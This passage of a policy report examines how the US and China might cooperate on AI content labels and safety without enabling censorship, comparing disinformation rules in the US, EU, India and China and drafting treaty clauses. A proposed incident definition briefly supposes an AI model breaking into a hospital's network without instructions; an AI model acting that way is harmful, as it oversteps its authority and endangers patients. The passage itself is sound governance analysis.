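China and the United States would have to exchange very little new information to cooperate on labels, because a file carries its label wherever people send it unless a platform strips it out. The useful parts of a Chinese label are the value 1, which marks the file as AI-generated, and the name of the AI service. The content number is useless to an American official who cannot see the provider's records. A C2PA record can hold more, so an exchange that preserved every field could expose a witness abroad more than it would expose a Chinese AI user.

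OCPL observes that Chinese users can make content with foreign tools and send it back into the Chinese internet, and that closing this gap would probably require international coordination on provenance. The gap is a problem when the content shows a fake flood, but it also protects someone in China who uses an American tool through a VPN to make a cartoon of Xi. The signed record names the American company, which has no duty to tell Chinese police whose account made the cartoon. Users would lose that protection if cooperation on provenance came to include police requests to identify them.

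An origin-only exchange is technically possible. Each side's software would read three things from the other's files: whether AI made the content, which company's tool made it, and whether the signature is valid. It would ignore platforms' suspicions that content is AI-made, and companies would not match content numbers to users for a foreign government. Western companies could refuse such requests, and their refusals would be easy to confirm. Beijing could not offer users in China the same protection, because Chinese law directs providers to share label information to help fight illegal activity. But the exchange would not make those users easier to identify.

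Officials could check much of each other's AI-generated content without a treaty. The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to give the public a free detection tool or a public specification for one, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A Chinese official could use these today to check a clip made with a European tool. If Chinese companies offered the same, officials elsewhere could check a suspicious clip without asking Beijing or revealing what they were investigating. These checks would work only if the file still carried the marks identifying it as AI-generated, and someone passing off a fake flood video as real would have every reason to remove them.

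The table compares what each system would require for that video.

| | C2PA | EU, Article 50 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary standard | Law | Law and mandatory standard |
| Content covered | Any supported file, including camera photos | AI-made content | AI-made content |
| Who must act | Nobody | The AI company; the maker only if a professional | The AI company, the platform and the maker; app stores check the tool |
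| Protection against forged marks | Signature required | Company chooses the method | Signature optional |
| History kept | Each signed step | None required | Latest platform only |
| Who can learn the maker's identity | Nobody from the record, unless it includes a name | Nobody from the mark | The AI company, which verifies users; the police can ask it |
| Is falsehood punished? | No | Not by Article 50; national law may | Yes, under other rules, with or without a label |

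## Do democracies agree that disinformation should be suppressed?

Democracies do not agree on whether disinformation should be suppressed. Since January 2025 the US government has treated official campaigns against false speech as censorship. The European Union leaves most false speech legal but expects large platforms to limit the harm it does. India requires labels on AI-made content and gives platforms three hours to obey a removal order. The three would therefore respond differently to a Chinese proposal for joint work against disinformation.

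### Washington turns against the word

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025), an executive order published in the Federal Register. He accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to suppress speech "under the guise of combatting" misinformation and disinformation. He barred officials from unconstitutionally abridging citizens' speech and told the attorney general to investigate the federal government's conduct over the previous four years.

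The order changed little in law, because the Constitution already forbade that conduct. Trump also presented his accusation as more settled than it was. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over the same contacts between officials and platforms because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused their harm, and it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

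In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. The office's predecessor had written a 2023 report accusing China of spending billions on information manipulation. If the subject came up in talks with Beijing, American negotiators would have fewer specialists to consult.

In July 2025 the administration applied the same view to AI. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. Twenty months earlier, the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which names disinformation as a risk that frontier AI may amplify. The framework is voluntary, so developers can still treat misinformation as a risk.

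The administration still worries about some fakes. According to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, officials described malicious deepfakes as a growing threat to individuals, institutions and the courts, where someone could submit fabricated evidence. Acting against forged evidence is easier to reconcile with the January order, because a judge hears both sides and decides one case without ruling on what the public may read.

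### Neutral models for federal buyers

In the same month, Trump signed a second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump's examples of failure include an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

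The order covers only federal purchasing, and Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. A company can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its ideological choices, for example by publishing its system prompt. If the company breaks the contract and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

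This is much milder than the Chinese filing system, which blocks a chatbot that fails from launching, because an American model that fails can still go to every other customer. Even so, officials would be judging a model's ideology, and the order defines ideology unevenly. The dogmas it lists include critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism, but no conservative equivalents. Psychologists also study unconscious bias, so a developer might struggle to tell whether a careful summary of their findings would count as scientific inquiry or as dogma.

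In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, began turning the principles into a standard contract clause. The first draft, quoted in MeriTalk, required "a neutral, nonpartisan tool". According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the government could test a system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time and cancel the contract over the result. It would not have to disclose its methods, so a company would have trouble contesting a failed test.

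The GSA revised the draft but kept the neutrality clause. In August four civil-liberties groups asked the agency to delete it. EPIC (2026), one of the four, reports that they objected to terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" because the draft doesn't explain how a developer should measure them. The government would use its own benchmarks to assess compliance, so an administration could press developers to change their models to suit its politics. The groups welcomed other changes, including stronger privacy safeguards.

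Ball and Hackemann also describe the Trump administration's pressure on technology companies to remove instructions about DEI from their models, which they count among governments' attempts to steer AI politically. Federal contracts could similarly affect the public if a company decided that training one model for everybody was cheaper than keeping a separate version for the government. The evidence so far does not show how often that happens.

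### How federal testers score Chinese models

The American government also checks whether foreign models repeat falsehoods. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does this work. The Action Plan directed CAISI to study models from China, including any "malign foreign influence" that might come with them.

CAISI's first report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, mostly on ability, cost and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that this part of the evaluation used 190 open-ended questions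 on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

The "four times" figure sounds larger than the underlying rates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. With one answer to each of the 190 questions, that would be about ten misleading answers in English and 23 in Chinese for DeepSeek, compared with four to six for the American models.

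In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. It reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the Party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI warned that these scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. It also presented the score as a measure of censorship, but the score measures agreement, so a model that refused every question could look uncensored.

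| Model tested | Published | State narratives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 5% of English answers, 12% of Chinese |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | About 7% in English, 26% in Chinese (different questions) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Not reported |

The emphasis seems to have moved away from models' politics in 2026. CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities and cost but did not test its politics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. On capability risk, it found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models and never refused any of ten tasks that involved building software exploits.

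In November the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees wrote mainly about dependence on cheap Chinese technology, copying from American models and cyberattacks, but they also warned that a company adopting a model takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it.

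*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), published in October for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reports results from hundreds of sensitive questions in several languages. Ozerov's short answer was "It's complicated". GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, answered with a plain yes when asked whether China violates human rights. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with an official position, whether or not the position is true. A correct statement that most countries recognise Beijing and not Taipei could therefore add to a model's score.

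So the administration that accuses its predecessor of censorship also decides which statements about China are false. CAISI publishes its findings but removes nothing, so its reports are more like FEMA's rumour corrections than takedowns. The reports also partly serve to advertise American AI. When the DeepSeek report appeared, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

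### What the EU asks of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, does not prohibit disinformation. It defines "illegal content" as content that other EU laws or a member state's laws forbid. Platforms must let users report such content, and national courts and authorities can order them to act on it. These duties do not cover most false statements, because most are legal.

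The EU deals with disinformation through a separate duty. Every year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks their services create for elections, public debate, public health and fundamental rights, including free expression, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If fake flood videos kept going viral, a platform might stop recommending them, cut off their advertising income, close networks of fake accounts or put a link to the emergency services beside the videos. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for failing to manage the risks, but the DSA does not let it order the platform to delete a particular lawful post.

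Under the DSA, people whose posts a platform removes or demotes are entitled to an explanation. They can complain to the platform and then take the case to an independent dispute body. In China, a person detained for spreading rumours can also go to court, but only after the punishment, and the DSA does not provide for detention.

Large companies including Google, Meta and TikTok have also signed a voluntary code on disinformation, which became part of the DSA's system in July 2025. The signatories promise, among other things, to work with fact-checkers and to keep advertising money away from sites that spread falsehoods. The code is not entirely voluntary, because regulators can use it as a benchmark when they judge whether a platform has done enough. X left an earlier version in 2023.

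Some member states go further than the DSA. A 2018 French law lets a judge order a platform to stop the spread of a false claim in the three months before a national election. The judge has 48 hours to decide, and the claim must be plainly false, deliberately spread, and boosted on a massive scale by artificial or automated means. This is removal of disinformation in the strict sense, though by court order.

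### The American charge and the European reply

American critics think that requiring platforms to reduce risks has the same effect in practice as ordering them to remove posts, because a company that faces a fine of 6 per cent of turnover under a vague standard has good reason to delete too much. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee made this argument in a July 2025 report. They added that platforms tend to keep a single set of rules worldwide, so European pressure also leads to the removal of Americans' posts.

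The critics' best evidence is a public letter that Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner in charge of the DSA, sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X. Breton reminded Musk of X's legal duties and warned about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said it had not approved the timing or wording. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor.

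The Commission replies that the DSA does not require anyone to remove lawful speech, and that platforms make nearly all their moderation decisions on their own initiative, under their own terms of service. Its first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, supports this. The Commission fined X for misleading users with its paid blue ticks, keeping a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers, not for leaving posts online. But a separate investigation into how X handled illegal content and disinformation was still open at the time.

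The claim that Brussels orders platforms to delete lawful opinions is therefore weak. It is plausible that Brussels gives them an incentive to do so, but this is hard to measure. The public database in which platforms record their moderation decisions only opened in September 2023, after the largest platforms' duties had begun, so it cannot show whether they removed fewer lawful posts before those duties applied.

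### India labels and removes

India's elected government wants both marks on AI-generated content and fast removal. In February 2026 it amended its internet rules to cover "synthetically generated information", which is audio or visual content that a computer has made or altered to seem real. AI tools must attach a prominent label and, where technically feasible, a permanent identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare such content and use technical means to check these declarations. Ordinary editing, such as correcting the colour in a photo, is exempt.

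The amendment also cut the deadline for platforms to obey removal orders from 36 hours to three. The orders can come from courts or authorised officials, and officials can cite grounds such as public order, national security and decency. A platform that ignores an order can lose its protection from liability for what users post. Three hours leaves little time to find a lawyer, let alone challenge the order, and the author of the post may learn of the order only when the post disappears.

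India's rules on AI tools directly restrict false content. Providers must take reasonable measures to stop people from using their tools to make unlawful content, including deceptive depictions of events that never happened. The fake flood in Xipeng would fit that description. In India, as in China, the tool's provider should have tried to block the video, and labeling it would not have been enough.

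Indian judges have set some limits on the government's power to suppress claims online. In 2023 the government gave itself the power to set up a fact-checking unit that would identify false or misleading claims about its own business. Platforms that kept such claims online would have risked losing their legal protection for what users post. The Bombay High Court struck the provision down in September 2024, but a year later the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the online portal through which officials send removal requests. In China, people accused of spreading rumours about the Gyirong flood had no comparable court to stop the police from judging claims about the government's own performance.

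### The content that nearly every state bans

Governments agree far more about suppressing sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults than about suppressing disinformation. Around the start of 2026, people were using Musk's chatbot Grok to digitally undress others in photographs, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India's IT ministry demanded changes, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the DSA.

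Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Because the ban covers the tools themselves, a regulator can act against an app before anyone posts a picture. A separate EU directive requires member states to make sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime by June 2027.

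The United States wants little done about false speech, but it does require platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes knowingly publishing such images a federal crime, whether they are real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. India gives platforms two hours after a complaint.

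Several Chinese rules cover the same images. One bans pornographic output from every chatbot and image generator open to the public. The deep synthesis rules require providers to tell users to get separate consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit, and the Civil Code forbids forging a person's likeness by technical means.

European and American lawmakers base their bans on the lack of consent, while China bans obscene material even when everyone involved is a willing adult. In 2025 a Shanghai court sent two developers of a companion chatbot to prison because its sexual conversations with users were obscene. A joint text that referred only to "obscene AI content" would therefore cover much more than all sides agree to ban.

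Even the narrow category includes disputed cases. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images of children made without a real child, so American prosecutors in such cases normally have to show that the material is obscene. Civil-liberties groups also warn that people will use the 48-hour rule to get lawful posts removed, since platforms have little time to check a request. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online.

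Still, these bans avoid the problem that makes disinformation so divisive, because no official has to decide what is true. The person in the picture can say that they did not consent, and an "AI-generated" label does not repair the harm.

### Remove, mark or leave alone

| | False claims in general | AI-made content | Sexual deepfakes of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Leave online; answer publicly | No general duty to mark | Crime to publish; removal within 48 hours |
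| European Union | Mostly legal; large platforms must reduce the risks | Mark | Tools banned; sharing to become a crime in every member state |
| India | Remove on order, on listed grounds | Label and identify | Removal within two hours |
| China | Remove, and often punish | Label | Banned, with all other pornography |

China wants false content removed and AI content marked. Among these democracies, India's government comes closest to that position, though Indian judges have more power to refuse. The EU mainly wants AI content marked and platforms made safer, with removal for content that is already illegal. The US federal government wants neither removal nor marking for disinformation, although California requires large AI providers to include hidden marks. The federal government does expect the models it buys to meet its own idea of neutrality.

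## How could an agreement between rivals cover safety without covering censorship?

If rival governments signed a general promise to fight disinformation, each would enforce its own definition of disinformation at home. An agreement limited to what AI systems can do looks safer, but translation, later additions and officials who want to read the text broadly could all weaken that limit.

Governments have negotiated comparable agreements before. China, Russia and their neighbours have a treaty on "information security", UN members negotiated a convention on cybercrime, and the United States and China exchanged a pledge on commercial hacking. Germany passed its 2017 platform law alone, but other governments copied it and cited it to justify their own laws.

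### What "information security" meant in Yekaterinburg

China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* in Yekaterinburg, Russia, in 2009. The same six countries founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security grouping, in 2001. The SCO lists the treaty as in force.

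In an annex, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization defines information security as the condition in which people, society and the state are safe from threats and "other negative impacts in the information space". That space includes whatever affects "individual and social consciousness". The definition therefore covers both keeping a network running and stopping citizens from reading what the state considers bad for them.

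The members agreed on six threats, including cybercrime, "information terrorism" and the spread of information harmful to another state's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". One sign of this last threat is information that distorts the picture of a state's political system or domestic policy. A foreign newspaper that blamed Chinese planners for the Gyirong disaster could fit that description. In the English version, each "Party", meaning each state, has the right to seek and spread information, and the law may restrict that right. The members also promised to monitor threats jointly and train specialists, but none has to hand over information if doing so would harm its national interests.

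In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed the idea to the UN General Assembly as a voluntary code. The *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2011), as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, would have states cooperate in "curbing dissemination of information" that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability. People would keep their freedom to find and share information "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations".

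All six founders submitted a revised code in January 2015. According to McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, they replaced the reference to national laws with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on free expression. But they quoted mostly the passage on permitted restrictions and left out privacy. McKune reads this as an attempt to make existing controls look compatible with international law. She also notes that Chinese officials have often pointed to the code when other governments accuse China of hacking, as if it proved good faith. The General Assembly had not adopted the code.

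The SCO's members already restricted similar things, so their treaty shows what governments write when none of them objects. It is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept from Washington. The treaty's definition is still a useful warning for AI. The Chinese term for information security contains the word *anquan*, and a definition of security that covers people's consciousness would cover a chatbot's opinions as easily as its ability to break into a network.

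### The UN cybercrime convention

Russia wanted a global treaty to replace the 2001 Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime that 82 countries have joined but Russia never signed. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* traces the plan to a 2016 forum of security services in St Petersburg. Russia sought to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the treaty it got deals mainly with hacking and fraud.

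China also tried to add a content offence to the treaty. In January 2023 it proposed that every member state make it a crime to publish "false information that could result in serious social disorder", including false information about natural disasters, according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*. The draft required intent but did not specify whether the publisher had to know that the information was false. The clause would have covered the Xipeng flood video and might have covered the Gyirong death tolls. Britain said that no offence in the treaty should undermine free expression. China's clause is not in the final text.

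The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi the following October. By 4 December 2026, 96 had signed and three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and the United States has not signed it.

Article 6 of the United Nations treaty contains its main safeguards. It requires states to carry out the treaty consistently with their obligations under human rights law, and forbids interpreting it as permitting the suppression of rights such as free expression. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, fully supported the ban on such interpretations but wanted the article to name the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Naming it would have mattered because a state's obligations depend largely on the treaties it has joined, and China signed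 the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-speech organisation, called the ban an important safeguard "in theory", but objected that the convention enables, and in some cases requires, police cooperation between countries with different human rights standards. According to Meduza, member states must be able to intercept internet traffic and store it for at least 90 days to answer foreign requests. They do not have to record everyone's traffic.

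These duties extend beyond hacking. States can also ask for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In China, spreading false disaster reports carries up to seven years in the worst cases. If China and Canada both ratified, a Chinese prosecutor could ask Canada for the records of an account that had posted a false death toll. Canada could refuse because the conduct was not a crime there, or because it suspected political persecution. A country with its own law against false news would have less reason to refuse.

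Human Rights Watch (2024) warned during negotiations over the UN Cybercrime Convention that the treaty's long title equated cybercrime with any crime committed through a computer system, and that governments could add more offences later through protocols. The General Assembly asked for a draft protocol in the same resolution that adopted the convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China submitted a proposal in August 2026 to make the intentional spread of false information using AI a crime. Under the proposal, firms that supplied criminals with advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they should have known about the crime. Russia's draft is broader, covering extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content.

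The EU wants any new offence to be clearly defined and specific to computers, and Norway opposes offences where technology does not materially change the conduct. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty duties. The United States questions whether the talks should go ahead before the convention takes effect, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider the matter.

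The convention is not yet in force, so nobody can tell how often states would use it against speech or how often others would refuse to help. But a content offence that failed in 2023 returned in 2026, with AI given as the reason for it.

### Germany's platform law and its imitators

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required social networks with more than two million registered users to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other unlawful posts within seven days. Fines ran up to €50 million. The Act defined unlawful content as content that German criminal law already banned, such as hate speech, insult and defamation. It did not include false news as such.

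*The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019) found that at least 13 countries, plus the EU, had adopted or proposed broadly similar rules within about two years. It sorted the countries by Freedom House's internet freedom ratings.

| Rating | Countries | Cited the German law |
|---|---|---|
| Not free | Belarus, Honduras, Russia, Venezuela, Vietnam | 4 of 5 (not Vietnam) |
| Partly free | India, Kenya, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore | 3 of 5 (not India or Kenya) |
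| Free | Australia, France, United Kingdom | 2 of 3 (not Australia) |

Members of Russia's ruling party introduced their bill less than two weeks after Germany adopted its law. Malaysia's communications minister defended the country's Anti-Fake News Act of 2018 by wrongly claiming that Germany had an anti-fake-news law too. A court then convicted a man who had said in a video that police took 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. The police said they took eight. Malaysia has since repealed the act.

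These counts measure similarity and citation, which don't establish that the German law caused the others. Mchangama and Fiss acknowledge that several of the governments already had harsh rules and could have tightened them anyway. A follow-up, *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020), added 11 countries, bringing the total to at least 25, including Egypt, which had been added earlier. Only four of the 11 had cited the German law. Justitia, a Danish think tank that argues for free speech, published both reports. Neither report compares these countries with similar ones that passed no such law.

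The German case involved no agreement, and it is about platforms, not AI. But it suggests that a democracy's reputation can help another government justify a stricter law, even if the democracy never intended this. With a joint text, that government could cite a document that both it and the democracy had signed.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2015, the two governments promised not to carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage, so stealing an aircraft design to help a manufacturer compete would break it, but stealing the same design for an air force would not.

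Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into fewer networks, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the pledge. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from companies around the world, and American officials accused Beijing of breaking the pledge.

The pledge covered neither ordinary spying nor what people publish, so it shows that the two governments can agree on a small part of a field where they disagree about the rest. Its failure is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because whether a theft broke the pledge depended on why the government had stolen something. Testers can find out whether a model helps with a nerve agent without knowing anyone's motives. Disinformation is more like commercial theft, since its definition also depends on intent.

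### How the harm could happen

The best-documented danger is that governments will cite an agreement to make censorship look legitimate. Malaysian and Russian politicians cited a German law, and Chinese officials cited a code that the UN had never adopted. A text can therefore make a policy look respectable even if it binds no one and the government describes it inaccurately. These precedents don't show that citing the texts changed how anyone was treated. Russia, for example, could already punish critics before the German law passed in 2017.

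Duties to hand over data could do more direct harm than diplomatic praise on AI safety, because a company's account records can identify the person who posted a death toll. This harm is still hypothetical under the UN convention, since it would need a treaty in force, a request for data and a government willing to comply.

There is less evidence that shared tools cause harm. The SCO's members promised joint monitoring and training, but these texts do not identify any program that a censor obtained as a result. Some safety tools have almost no other use. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. However, censors can also use classifiers that block questions.

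An agreement can grow after governments sign it. The cybercrime protocol is one example, and an AI agreement would face the same pressure to expand as the technology spreads into other areas.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why

People who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular action. In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". In one of his examples, people who value nature for its own sake and people who hope it will yield new medicines can both support protecting endangered species.

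Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Yi Zeng and colleagues made a similar case for AI in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that Europe and North America can sometimes settle practical questions with East Asia despite different values, and that the regions can cooperate on some areas of AI without agreeing on all of them. They also thought that misunderstanding caused more of the mistrust than people usually suppose.

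*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, applies Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to people who work on AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers, two groups that often favour the same policies for different reasons. Neither group controls a police force, as the governments in Washington and Beijing do, so the proposal is only indirectly relevant to an agreement between those governments.

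The Lima statement on nuclear weapons fits the idea well, because neither president had to explain why humans should keep the decision.

The main objection to vague terms is that they favour whoever enforces them at home. Sunstein was writing about people who share a legal system, where a court eventually decides what a loose phrase covers, but the United States and China have no such court. If both promised to "counter harmful information", American officials could do little with the phrase because of the First Amendment, while Chinese police could add it to the reasons they already give for censorship. Kimmel is right that terms the two countries define differently have little effect between them, but they may have more effect inside a country where nobody can challenge the official reading.

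The objection is decisive against agreements that describe the action vaguely. It is much weaker when the text leaves the reasons open but describes the action precisely enough for an outsider to see whether a government has done it. Precise wording is not enough if it describes a motive, as the 2015 pledge showed. Precision also makes a text harder to negotiate, and diplomats under pressure to announce something will be tempted to settle for a phrase like "information integrity".

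### Clauses for the whole agreement

Under Article 6 of the cybercrime convention, states promise to respect rights while they carry out the treaty, and they disagree about what that requires. Negotiators on AI could instead take speech out of the agreement altogether:

> This agreement concerns what AI systems can do and how software marks their output. Neither government will cite it as a reason to remove, restrict or punish anything that a person publishes.

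A breach would be easy to see, because an official who cites the agreement has to name it. Beijing would give up little, and nobody in China would gain protection from the police. But Washington could quote the agreement in response if a Chinese official defended a punishment as part of a joint effort on AI safety.

The Chinese version should name the dangers, such as help with weapons and loss of human control, rather than rely on the word *anquan*. Both governments should have to sign again before the agreement covers any new subject.

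The table applies the three tests from the start of the report to five possible items, assuming negotiators adopt the limits suggested below.

| Item | What it targets | Who decides | Can the person affected contest it? | Risk of censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | What a system did | The government that reports its own model | Little need, if reports name no users | Low |
| Joint testing for biological misuse | What a system can do | Specialists who can repeat the test | Developers can; researchers refused an answer depend on the developer | Low |
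| Mutually readable labels | Where a file came from | Software, using a list of trusted signers | Only through the platform | Low to moderate |
| Consultation on a suspect video | Officials' reaction to content | Each government | Not if posts disappear in the meantime | Low in the United States, higher in China |
| Common standard on harmful content | What content says | Each country's police or regulators | Depends on the courts at home | High |

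### An incident channel

A definition of an incident that kept to capability risk might read:

> An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, by its own actions or by helping a user, causes or nearly causes death, serious injury or major damage to property or computer networks. Publishing information is not an incident, whatever its effects.

Such an agreement would cover a model that broke into a hospital's network without instructions. It would also cover a call in which a cloned voice tricked an operator into shutting down a power station, because the caller published nothing. It would not cover a forged video, even if the video set off panic buying.

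The exclusion has a drawback, because panic can kill people. Governments could still warn each other about dangerous fakes through their embassies, as long as they didn't call the warnings AI safety reports.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that reporting schemes also have to settle how serious an event must be to be reported, what a report contains and who receives it. A report could give the model's name, what it did and what the developer has done about it, and leave out users' names and prompts. The reporting government would decide for itself whether an incident had happened. It would have little to gain by inventing failures in its own country's models, and would be more likely to keep quiet about real ones.

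### Joint testing for biological misuse

The danger here is that a word like "biosecurity" will stretch. It could take in arguments about where Covid-19 began, or posts like the ones the American military spread against the Sinovac vaccine. The wording should therefore say what the tests leave out:

> The two governments will test whether an AI system gives a user meaningful help in making, altering or spreading a biological agent that could cause mass casualties. The tests will not cover statements about the origin, spread or official handling of any disease.

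Testers should measure what a model can do, using a version without refusal training. Such a test does not produce a list of forbidden subjects or reveal anything about how to stop a model from discussing them. The two sides would probably also want to know whether the safeguards on the public version work. To check this, they could exchange failure rates without sharing the classifiers or training examples.

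Following the example of the Cold War locks, each government could keep its test questions secret, run them on its own country's models, and share only the scoring method and the results. But each would have to trust the other's figures, at least until the two had tested some models jointly with questions drawn from published research.

If an agreement results in strict limits, vaccine researchers are the most likely to suffer, because models would begin to refuse their ordinary questions. Developers would need to give verified laboratories fuller access, or at least a way to complain.

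### Mutually readable labels

An exchange of labels limited to origin could be worded like this:

> Each side's software will read three facts from a file: whether an AI system made or altered it, which company ran that system, and whether the signature is valid. Neither government will use this arrangement to identify a user, or treat a missing label as evidence that a file is genuine or fake.

The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for limiting what an inspector can see. According to Bucknall and colleagues, its members may fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors, at a resolution agreed in advance. The equivalent for labels is a published program that reads the three facts and discards the rest of the record, including the time and place.

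A program can check a signature, but people have to choose which signers to trust. Each government could leave the other's companies off its list of trusted signers for commercial reasons. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use standards bodies to advance their own interests, though they think the most influential bodies still work well. An independent body should keep the list and publish its reasons for removing a signer.

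The ban on identifying users covers only requests made under this arrangement, so police could still try another route, such as the cybercrime convention once it is in force. An American company would have no duty under that convention unless the United States joined it. Australia, Britain and Canada have signed it, so protection for their companies' users would depend on whether those governments were willing to refuse requests.

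Someone whose genuine photograph carries a forged AI label would have to appeal to the platform that displays the photograph. Both governments could require platforms to let uploaders dispute foreign labels, including signed ones.

### A few hours before reacting to a suspect video

The main risk in Dong's pause for consultation is that Chinese censors would use it to remove real footage. The wording could at least rule that out on paper:

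> When either government asks for a consultation about a recording, officials on both sides will wait up to six hours before publicly blaming the other. Neither government will ask a platform, news outlet or person to remove or hold back anything because of the consultation.

The promise about platforms would be hard to enforce. Outsiders can often see that posts have disappeared, but censors seldom give their reasons. If the two governments published the time and subject of each consultation within a week, journalists could compare it with what disappeared from the Chinese internet in those hours. That would reveal any pattern, but only after the posts had been removed.

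The officials should also exchange only technical findings about the file, such as signs of editing. They should not rule jointly on whether the event in the video took place. If they did, someone who had shared the video in good faith would face a verdict from two governments that no court could review.

If Beijing refused the sentence about platforms, Washington could still get much of the benefit. Without signing anything, an American president can wait six hours before accusing China and ask Beijing about a video over the existing channels.

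### A common standard on harmful content

China's 2023 proposal on false information, the obvious starting point for such a standard, does badly on all three tests. It targets what people publish. Each country's police would decide which statements were false and what counted as "serious social disorder". A person could dispute the decision only in that country's courts, probably after an arrest.

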